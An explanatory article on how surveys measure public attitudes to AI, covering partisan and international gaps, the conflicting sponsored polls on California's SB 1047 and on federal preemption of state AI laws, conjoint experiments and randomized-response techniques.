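In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 61% of Democrats feared that AI would take a job in their household, compared with 47% of Republicans. The article mentions that the Democratic Party attracts more college graduates. Their office jobs may look easier to automate, which could explain the gap, but Quinnipiac's results fit this explanation poorly. Graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to be very concerned about AI (39% and 38%), and graduates were less likely to expect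 AI to do more harm than good.

Surveys have produced different results on whether employed Democrats worry more than employed Republicans about AI's effect on their own jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. When Quinnipiac asked about AI making their jobs obsolete, 24% of employed Democrats and 26% of employed Republicans were concerned. Losing some hours is milder and more likely than having a job become obsolete, which may explain Annenberg's higher figures, though it doesn't obviously explain the gap between the parties there.

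### How far apart the parties are now

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider partisan gap than Pew's. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious, a difference of 24 points. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its percentages call for more caution. But bogus respondents who pick answers without regard to party would make the parties look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain a wide gap.

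Random-sample surveys have found equally wide party gaps on other questions. In a September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The table orders several questions by the size of the party gap.

| Question | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
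| More concerned than excited | Pew | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| More harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| Very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Very concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
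| Government does too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 88% | 59% | 29 |

On Quinnipiac's question about concern, the gap between Democrats and Republicans is 11 points if people who are "somewhat" concerned are counted and 21 points if they are not. Most people in both parties are concerned, but Democrats are more intensely so. Pew's question has no answer option for intense concern, which may be why its gap is small. Using an opt-in panel doesn't consistently widen the gap, since YouGov's was narrower than AP-NORC's on the pace of AI.

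The partisan gap also depends on how a survey treats independents. Quinnipiac and YouGov report them separately, while Pew and Annenberg group those who lean towards a party with its members. Committed members of the two parties usually differ more than leaners do, so leaving leaners out tends to widen the gap.

A 7-point gap means that party is a weak predictor of a person's answer. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans answered as Pew's respondents did, 105 would be mainly concerned, and 53% of those would be Democrats. If they answered YouGov's question as its respondents did, 82 would call the risks very serious, and 65% of those would be Democrats. Answers to YouGov's question are more closely related to party, but guessing that someone who called the risks very serious is a Democrat would still be wrong about a third of the time.

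Pew's data show little sign that the public is splitting into two distant camps, which would make both ends of the scale grow. Only the concerned share grew between 2021 and 2026. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 45% to 37%, and the excited share halved from 18% to 9%. The parties are also closer together on this question than they were in 2021, although the gap has widened since 2025.

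Mentioning politicians brings party loyalty into the answers, although none of these questions measures how much partisans dislike each other. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than him in eight policy areas. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But it was far wider than the 24-point gap over whether the government regulates AI too little.

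Most adults don't trust one party over the other to handle AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. A legislator seeking support from both parties could reasonably start with workers and human control, though people who agree on a goal may still disagree about a particular bill.

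### Comparing countries

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys within a week of each other, each covering 37 countries, with headlines that give opposite impressions. Pew's was *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), and Gallup's was *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). In 34 of Gallup's countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

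The two reports don't contradict each other, because people can feel good about AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. An older Pew survey, from 2025, is harder to reconcile with Gallup's. It asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, or felt both equally. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. Pew found no country where "more excited" was the most common answer.

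The form of the questions probably explains part of this. Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Gallup first asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, and many objected to choosing. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup switched to separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry. People can say yes to both, and someone who is mildly happy about AI counts as positive without having to be excited. The survey was also designed to skip attitude questions for people who had never heard of AI.

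In some places people are more likely to say yes to a yes-or-no question, whatever its subject, which inflates both the happy and the worried shares. Comparing the two shares within one country is therefore safer than comparing the worried share in Ireland with the worried share in India. Where people give interviewers pleasant answers out of politeness, even the comparison within a country will be too favourable.

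Translation can also create differences between countries. If a language's nearest word for "worried" is closer to "afraid", fewer people will say it applies to them. People also interpret "AI" differently. Most people in Gallup's trial interviews took it to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every such tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup's final version describes common uses and names tools familiar in each country. That makes the question easier to answer, but people in different countries may be judging different products.

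ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that an average of 57% of people Gallup surveyed had never used AI. Gault gives 43% as the median share who use it daily, but the two figures add up to 100%, so the 43% is probably the share who have ever used it. Gallup's 48 trial interviews suggested that many nonusers can give reasons for their opinions, so their answers aren't necessarily nonattitudes, but that is too few interviews to settle the question for 37 countries.

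Online surveys leave out people who lack internet access. Ipsos (2025) surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries online for Google, while Pew Research Center (2025) conducted its international interviews mainly by phone or face to face. Pew found that people who use the internet less often are more likely to be concerned about AI, so online surveys can understate concern. In a hypothetical country where half the adults are online, and 20% of those online and 40% of the rest are mainly concerned, the true figure is 30%, but an accurate survey of internet users would report 20%. Because more people are offline in poorer countries, online surveys tend to exaggerate how much more positive those countries are about AI than rich ones.

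Pew's education categories depend on a country's income level. People who finished upper secondary school fall in the lower category in high-income countries but in the higher one in middle-income countries. A finding that less educated people worry more about AI therefore doesn't refer to the same group in every country.

Global averages can also shift because the list of countries has changed. Ipsos has run an annual survey called the AI Monitor since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the survey's set of countries has varied, and reports that 52% of respondents in 2025 said AI products made them nervous, up 2 points in a year. If 30 countries averaged 50%, adding two where 80% are nervous would raise the average by almost 2 points, even if nobody changed their mind. Comparing only the countries surveyed in both years avoids this problem.

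Three pollsters using different questions all found Americans unusually negative about AI. The United States was one of Gallup's three exceptions. In Pew's 2025 survey, only Italy matched the American level of concern, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found that Americans were the most likely among people in 32 countries to expect AI to make their national economy worse. People in Canada, Australia and Britain were also more nervous and less excited than most.

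Worry about AI extends beyond the West, although Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that it "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". Gallup's other two exceptions are Egypt and Palestine, though he points out that war and hardship may affect how people there feel about everything. Pew also found that roughly half of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI. Lippert's report says concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, but in 2025 South Korea had one of the lowest levels Pew recorded, at 16%, slightly below India's 19%.

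### Whether behaviour matches the answers

Survey answers can be tested against what people do. Americans report using AI more while viewing it less favourably. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac that they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share with a negative view of AI's effect on daily life rose by 11 points. However, reported use is also a survey answer, and some people may conceal that they use AI.

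People may sincerely worry about AI even as they use it more. A designer may use an image generator because her competitors do, while wishing that none of them had it. People also distinguish their own prospects from everyone else's. In Quinnipiac's survey, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that their own job would become obsolete.

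At any one time, however, people who use AI more tend to like it more. In August 2025, NORC found that 59% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives thought it would make society better, compared with 55% of weekly users, 37% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity with AI builds confidence. People who already trust AI may also be more willing to use it, and Diego-Rosell says Gallup's data can't show which comes first.

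Surveys by NORC and Quinnipiac did not find the public becoming steadily more favourable to AI as its use spread in 2025. Between April and November, NORC's figures show that the share of adults who never used AI personally fell from 51% to 38%, while the other three usage groups grew. If each group had kept its August opinions throughout, this shift alone would have raised the favourable share of the public from roughly 34% to 38%. But NORC measured 37% in both August and November, and in Quinnipiac's surveys the favourable share fell by 4 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Perhaps the new users kept their doubts, or some existing users became less favourable. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that critics will change their minds once they try its product.

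Worried answers also don't show how much AI matters to people when they vote. Annenberg and AP-NORC asked which politicians or party would handle AI better, but someone can have a firm answer to that and still vote based on food prices. To measure this, pollsters have to make people choose, for example by having them rank AI against other issues or pick between candidates who differ on several issues.

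A vote on a specific project would be a stricter test because it produces an official count. Data centres are a good candidate because the national polls on them agree unusually well. Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Annenberg, which let people say they were neutral, found 49% opposed and 21% in favour. Among people who took a side, opposition was 73% in the Quinnipiac survey and 70% in the Annenberg survey. Offering a neutral option made little difference to the balance of opinion on data centres, although it changed the balance on AI in general a lot.

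Even so, those national polls were not designed to forecast a local referendum and would not do so reliably. In Annenberg's survey 30% were neutral, and a data centre would narrowly win if all of them voted for it. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that most of these people would lean against it, but voters would be judging a particular site, with its own promises of jobs and tax revenue, after a campaign. To learn whether attitudes to data centres predict votes, a pollster would have to survey a random sample of local voters shortly before a referendum, using the wording on the ballot, and publish the result before the count.

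## Sponsored polls and the effect of question wording

Groups with a stake in a bill often commission polls and publish the results while lawmakers are deciding. Supporters and opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 both did this in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write plans for preventing disasters such as mass casualties, and would have let the state's attorney general sue some developers whose models caused harm. It covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training, and The American Prospect reported that no known model was thought to have cost that much.

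The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians in July and found 59% for the bill and 20% against. In August the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that found 28% for and 46% against. AIPI then wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, and their September poll found 62% for and 25% against. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of that month.

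Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, was +39 points in July, −18 in August and +37 in September. A legislator who saw only one of the first two polls and expected the other to match it would have been off by 57 points.

### What each poll asked

The table compares the questions in Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) with those in Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, and in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. *SB 1047 Survey* reproduces AIPI's July questionnaire.

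| | AIPI, July | Promoted by the Chamber, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | Create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | Require safety protocols, audits and certification, and create a state board |
| Whom it would affect | Companies that develop advanced AI | "Small startup companies" | Developers of large AI models |
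| Penalties | Liability, as above | Possibly tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats" | Civil actions by the attorney general |
| Arguments for | AI could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons, so developers must take precautions | None | The same |
| Arguments against | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving and taking jobs and investment with them | Harm to open-source AI and more concentrated power in the industry |
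| Neither for nor against | 22%, "not sure" | 26%, "neutral" | 13% |
| For / against | 59% / 20% | 28% / 46% | 62% / 25% |

The August question was misleading about who would pay, since few small startups can spend $100 million on training. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill and pointed to its passages on financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, but the question attached them to companies that the bill mostly left alone. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

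AIPI's July question was fairer, though it also favoured the bill. AIPI summarised opponents as saying that supporters were "fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound rude, and left out the new state agency that the bill, as then drafted, would have created. When AIPI asked about eight elements of the bill separately, 74% supported requiring safety measures but only 53% supported the agency, the lowest figure of the eight. The August question opened with the agency and never mentioned safety.

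### How much of the swing came from wording

All three polls used online samples of about 1,000 people. The July poll's stated margin of error was 5.2 points, so it was about as precise as a simple random sample of 355. Even so, sampling error on the change in net support between July and August was only about 10 points.

A real change in opinion is also unlikely to explain the difference. AIPI's *Poll* reports a survey from 4 and 5 August in which 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Interviews for the poll the Chamber promoted began four days later. Net support would have had to fall by 58 points in about a week and then recover by 55 points within five weeks.

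Lawmakers softened the bill in mid-August and dropped the new agency, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls "now-defunct". The amended bill kept a smaller oversight board. The amendments may have raised support in September, but they can't explain the difference between the July and August polls, because both were taken earlier.

The samples may have differed too. AIPI interviewed voters in July and likely voters in September, while the August poll interviewed likely voters. AIPI weighted its samples on education, gender, race, past vote and how engaged people were with surveys. Rosenblatt's memo doesn't mention any weighting. But an excess of Republicans in the August sample would not be enough to explain its result. Republicans in July supported the bill by 44% to 33%, so even an entirely Republican sample that answered the July question the same way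 would have shown net support of +11, 29 points above the published August figure.

The "neutral" option doesn't explain the swing either. Among people who took a side, 75% supported the bill in July, 38% in August and 71% in September. If everyone who chose "neutral" in August had supported the bill, it would have led by only 54% to 46%.

Wording therefore probably accounts for most of the 57 points, if wording includes the preceding question. The polls differed in nearly every respect, so nobody can tell which words mattered most. A pollster could find out by randomly including or omitting each clause, such as the one about fines for startups. With 1,000 respondents, about 500 would see that clause and 500 would not, which is enough to detect an effect of roughly 6 points. The pollster could test several other clauses on the same respondents at the same time.

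### Why wording changes answers

Most people had probably thought little about this bill before a pollster described it, so many of their answers may have been nonattitudes. AIPI's July results give some sign of this. When asked how their representatives should vote, 38% said they were not sure. A later question asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure", and nearly everyone picked one of the three, apparently including many who had been unsure about the vote.

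In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. People who make up an answer may work out a sensible one from the facts in the question, the only ones they have, rather than choose at random.

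A question that supplies only one side's facts can produce that side's answer. The poll promoted by the Chamber used such a question against the bill. *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, an organisation linked to one of the bill's co-sponsors, used one in its favour. The question described the bill to voters across the country as requiring companies to test for risks such as a power grid shutdown and add "reasonable safeguards". It included no opposing argument, and 78% supported the bill while 12% opposed it.

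Single words can also matter. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, randomly varies whether it asks about spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor". The share who say the government spends too little is usually around 40 points higher for "assistance to the poor". "State bureaucrats" may have a similar effect to "welfare", since "the attorney general" would make enforcement sound more respectable.

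Small changes in wording don't always have large effects. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), sponsored by a network of technology executives, showed each half of its sample a different version of one statement. When the statement said that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, 64% agreed and 17% disagreed. When it referred to "large states like California or Texas" instead, 60% agreed and 23% disagreed. The drop in agreement could be due to chance, but chance would not easily explain the rise in disagreement. Perhaps some people liked the idea of their own state, or one they admire, setting the rules.

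Balanced information can also change answers. In the joint September poll, 62% supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it on the first question, which included an argument from each side. After more arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When the poll named prominent people and organisations on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then 15.

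Some of that decline may reflect the change in question, because someone can support a bill and still find its opponents more convincing on a particular point. The names may also have mattered, since the share of Democrats on the supporters' side fell from 61% after the arguments to 50% after the names, while the Republican share went from 46% to 47%. The named critics included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and the supporters included Elon Musk. Democrats may have been following people they trusted, but the poll didn't randomly vary the names, so it can't separate the effect of the names from that of the accompanying arguments.

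Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in a 1974 experiment on the causes of crime. About 60% of one random group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, while 57% of another agreed that social conditions were more to blame. These can't both be majority views, so a campaigner could have claimed majority support for either by choosing which statement to read out.

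In TechNet's November poll, each respondent rated eight statements in a row about AI rules, and agreeing with any of them favoured the sponsor's position. Agreement ranged from about 60% to just over 70%. Some of that agreement probably reflects real opinion, but the poll included no opposite statements that would show how much. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a survey that did use some reversed statements, including one supporting and one opposing regulation that slows AI development. The survey didn't vary its wording systematically, because that would have made it too long.

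Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States. When this question came first, 36% said yes. The share rose to 73% when people were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed to work in communist countries, presumably because refusing would then have looked unfair.

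Just before asking about SB 1047, the August poll told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. It then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important. Respondents who had just called this important had a reason to oppose a bill that might drive companies away.

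Answer options also affect results, as the middle answer did in national surveys. People who choose "neutral" may differ from those who choose "not sure", because "neutral" sounds like a considered position and "not sure" means admitting ignorance. In experiments by Schuman and Presser, around a fifth of the sample typically chose an explicit "don't know" when it was offered, often with little change in the balance among everyone else. That fits the SB 1047 polls, where the balance among people who took a side changed far more than the share who took none.

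Removing the "not sure" option can turn uncertainty into apparent support or opposition. Economic Security Project Action first found 78% in support of the bill, 12% opposed and 10% not sure. It then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no third answer, and 80% said sign while 20% said reject. Most of the uncertain voters seem to have chosen "reject", but support also rose by two points. Economic Security California Action led its press release with the 80%.

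Some safeguards take very little effort. AP-NORC (2025), for instance, showed half of its sample a question's answer options in reverse order, so that any advantage of being listed first would largely cancel out.

### Polls on blocking state AI laws

Sponsored polls disagreed again in 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, a kind of federal override that lawyers call "preemption". The House passed a budget bill in May that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the provision 99 to 1. Some Republicans tried in November to add a similar measure to a military spending bill.

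| Sponsor and date | What the question asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A ten-year block on state AI laws | 59% opposed |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Congress blocking states from regulating AI for ten years | 18% for, 55% against, 27% not sure |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Adding a block on state AI regulation to a military spending bill | 19% for, 57% against, 24% not sure |
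| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |

All the sponsors had a position on the issue. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) acknowledges that the institute's own scholars had criticised the ten-year block on state AI laws for leaving children and families unprotected. The June question was short and gave no arguments, but it left unclear whether federal rules would replace the state laws. People who assumed that nothing would replace them had an extra reason to object.

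The November question in the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* mentioned a military spending bill, which gave people a reason to object that had nothing to do with AI, yet opposition was only 2 points higher than in June. The institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 43% of Trump voters opposed the measure, 25% supported it, and the rest were unsure.

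TechNet's poll question had people choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own", which makes state regulation sound chaotic. Respondents could not answer "both" or "not sure", although the instructions were to choose "even if neither is exactly right". The question also did not mention that the national policy would cancel existing state laws, or specify whether it would be strict or lenient.

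Both sets of results can be accurate. If the same voters had answered both November questions, at least 28% would have wanted a single national policy while opposing the block, since 71% and 57% add up to 128%. These views are consistent, because a voter may want one strong federal law and refuse to give up state laws until Congress passes it.

Questions that let respondents give both levels of government a role support this reading. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online, and opposition to the ban in its poll rose from 59% to 70% when the question included a child-protection argument. In a May 2026 Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026), 51% of voters said the federal government should have a great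 deal of responsibility for AI, and 39% said the same of state governments.

The SB 1047 polls show a similar contrast. In August, 51% of likely California voters said the federal level was best for AI policy and 25% said the state level. In the joint September poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% said only the federal government should regulate. Many people seem to have answered differently when asked to suppose that Congress would do nothing, which was the situation California faced in practice.

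TechNet also asked its main question twice. Its June poll, *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), asked voters before and after a series of mostly one-sided statements about China, startups and conflicting state laws. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 76%, and in November it rose from 71% to 75%. TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) used the higher figure, from after the statements, in its headline. Campaigns often ask a question twice to learn which arguments work, and that is a reasonable use of a poll, but the first figure better measures what voters think before they hear the campaign's arguments.

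The increase was small given how many statements people read, perhaps because some wanted to stay consistent with their first answer. It might have been larger if a separate random group had read the statements before answering for the first time.

The Institute for Family Studies also overinterpreted some of its evidence. The institute's *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin* describes a September 2025 survey that asked 2,000 people whether Congress should prioritize children's safety or helping the AI industry. The institute later counted the 9-to-1 result as evidence against preemption. But someone who prioritizes children's safety could still support a national law that overrides state laws, particularly if it protected children.

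The institute's next study was more careful. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked almost 6,200 Americans whether a description of a congressional candidate made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Each respondent saw one description, of a Democrat or a Republican who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harming children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants for data centres. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, differences between the groups' answers should mostly reflect the descriptions.

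Both parties' voters favoured candidates who supported liability. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral on limiting state regulation. Republicans in strongly Republican states penalised Republican candidates who supported such limits, while Republicans in Democratic states favoured them. The result in Democratic states fits poorly with the study's claim that no pro-AI position wins votes. Toscano and Stone also warn that people's statements about changing their vote deserve some scepticism.

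Organisations opposed to preemption were still releasing polls in 2026. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported surveys from the districts of two members of Congress sponsoring a preemption bill. Local polls can put more pressure on a legislator than national ones, but their wording needs the same scrutiny.

### Forcing trade-offs with a conjoint experiment

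People who are asked about one policy at a time can approve of nearly everything. All eight elements of SB 1047 had majority support in AIPI's July poll, even the unpopular agency. A conjoint experiment instead shows people two proposals, each a random combination of features, and asks which they prefer, so they may have to accept a feature they dislike to get one they care about more.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. If one proposal promotes safety but comes from technology firms, and the other promotes innovation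 but comes from governments, a person who wants both safety and government control has to decide which matters more.

Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The researchers calculated how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaging over their other features. The comparison is fair because features were assigned at random, so proposals for safety came from governments as often as proposals for innovation did.

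People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time compared with 44%. This understates the preference in direct contests, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and people could not choose between safety and innovation. If x is the share choosing safety when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × x = 56%,

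which gives an x of about 60%. That is a clear majority for safety, though four choices in ten went the other way. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In the seven countries combined, left–right ideology made no significant difference to these preferences. This doesn't show that American parties agree, because the ideology questions were about economic matters such as income equality and public ownership.

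A conjoint experiment leaves less room for agreement bias because respondents have no single statement to agree with, but its results still depend on wording. "People's safety against AI harms" includes the benefit of regulation, while "technological innovation in AI" leaves out the purpose of the innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by describing the benefits and risks of AI before each set of choices. The proposals also rest on the assumption that a safety rule would make people safer, which many opponents of SB 1047 disputed.

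Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to AI is out of line with what the public wants, but their ratings suggest that many respondents would accept either approach while preferring one. People also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint between opposition and support. The samples came from an online panel company, with quotas for age, gender and education, so the usual doubts about such panels apply.

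For a bill like SB 1047, a pollster could vary the spending threshold, the maximum fine and whether a new agency enforces the rules. The results would show a legislator which amendments were likely to win or lose support, which a single question about the whole bill can't show.

### Writing questions with an opponent

The joint September poll addressed the most obvious problem with the earlier ones, that one side chose all the wording. AIPI says it is needed to "both gauge and shape public opinion", which gives it an incentive to prefer wording that helps its cause, while Ball had the opposite incentive. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written from the supporters' side, calls the poll an "adversarial collaboration", a study designed jointly by people who disagree.

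If each side can reject a phrase, claims like the one about small startups are unlikely to end up in the question. The result is also harder to dismiss. Ball opposed the bill, but he helped write a question that showed support leading by 37 points, so a fellow opponent could not easily blame the wording on the bill's supporters. The joint result was close to AIPI's own, which suggests that the flaws in AIPI's July question had not inflated support by much.

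But two authors don't represent everyone in a dispute. The joint question's argument against the bill was that it could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, while the Chamber's argument was about jobs and investment. A business group could reasonably object that its case was missing, but adding every group's case would make a long question longer. The first question already ran to nearly 150 words.

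Even with agreed wording, respondents may also have had no opinion before the poll. The joint poll estimates what Californians say after reading a few sentences from each side. That is useful for planning a public campaign, but their answers may differ from what they thought beforehand. The poll cannot show what they would say after the longer, balanced briefings used in organised deliberation. Agreed wording also doesn't correct for differences between people who join online panels and the wider population.

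Opponents who write a poll together still have to decide which result to publicise. AIPI's headline said that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, which was true of the first question. After respondents were told who supported and criticised the bill, the ratio was about 1.5. The two sides should therefore agree on the main question before they see any answers, and commit to publishing the results of the others. They should also randomise the order of the arguments. In the joint question, the warning about biological weapons came last, just before people chose.

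Consultation is an easier alternative when the two sides can't agree. For a survey of Californians, Carnegie California (2025) took suggestions from advisers in government, universities, industry and civil society but kept sole control of the questions. Advisers can point out loaded phrases but can't delay the survey by withholding approval. However, the pollster can ignore their advice, so critics have less reason to accept the results than if they had helped write the questions.

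## Survey techniques that hide each person's answer

Careful wording doesn't help when people understand a question but choose to answer untruthfully. Indirect questioning methods estimate how common a sensitive behaviour or attitude is without asking people to state their own openly. This gives people less reason to lie, but the methods need much larger samples than direct questions. If respondents misunderstand the instructions, the estimate can also be less accurate than one from a direct question.

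### When people have a reason to misreport

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people distort a sensitive answer only when four conditions all hold. They have an audience in mind, believe it could learn or guess their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. The table applies these conditions to two invented workers.

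| Condition | Illustrator who uses AI privately | Office worker told to embrace AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | Other illustrators | Managers |
| How it could learn the answer | Her professional association runs the survey | The survey arrives through the firm's own system |
| Answer it prefers | "I never use it" | "I use it every day" |
| Price of another answer | Lost friends and referrals | A poor appraisal |

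If the illustrator is sure that nobody can connect her answer to her, or doesn't care what other illustrators think, she has no reason to mislead others. But people can also misreport to protect their self-image. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on misreporting, distinguishes people who fear punishment or financial loss, people who fear disapproval and people who don't want to think badly of themselves. Hiding answers from others doesn't make the last group more truthful, though asking what their colleagues do may help.

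Some people hide their use of AI. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 125 cases of this from chatbot users, including one in which a user hid it in creative work because his audience tended to mistrust AI. The team then gave 300 people hypothetical scenarios. When the task was looking up general information, 16% said they would prefer to hide their use of a chatbot even if someone asked. For five other kinds of task, including creative writing and paid work, the figure was 54%.

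In a polarized community, the two sides care about the approval of different groups, so they can misreport in opposite directions. For example, illustrators might understate their use of AI by 10 percentage points while office workers overstate theirs by 10.

| | Illustrators: true, reported | Office workers: true, reported | True gap | Reported gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office workers use AI more | 40%, 30% | 60%, 70% | 20 points | 40 points |
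| Illustrators use AI more | 60%, 50% | 40%, 50% | 20 points | None |

The same two pressures double the gap in one case and hide it in the other. If the groups are equally large, the survey's total is the correct 50% both times, so a pollster who checked only the total against reliable records would find nothing wrong.

### Randomized response

Stanley Warner proposed the first method of this kind in 1965. Suppose a pollster gives each illustrator a spinner that points to "I have sold work made with an image generator" 70% of the time and to "I have never sold work made with an image generator" the other 30%. The illustrator spins it out of the pollster's sight and says only whether the statement it lands on is true of her.

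Let π be the share who have sold such work. They say yes when they get the first statement, and everyone else says yes when they get the second, so

share saying yes = 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4 × π.

If 42% say yes, π is (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 30%.

A yes doesn't show that a particular illustrator has sold AI-generated work. Of 1,000 illustrators, 300 have, and about 210 of them get the first statement and say yes. Of the 700 who haven't, about 210 get the second statement and also say yes. So only about half of the yeses come from illustrators who have sold AI-generated work. The protection is still partial, because for someone who knows nothing else about an illustrator, a yes raises the chance that she has sold such work from 30% to 50%.

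This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 3 for a direct question. A spinner that splits 60 to 40 protects respondents more, since a yes raises the chance only to 39%, but the margin grows to 15 points. With a 50 to 50 split, the answers contain no information.

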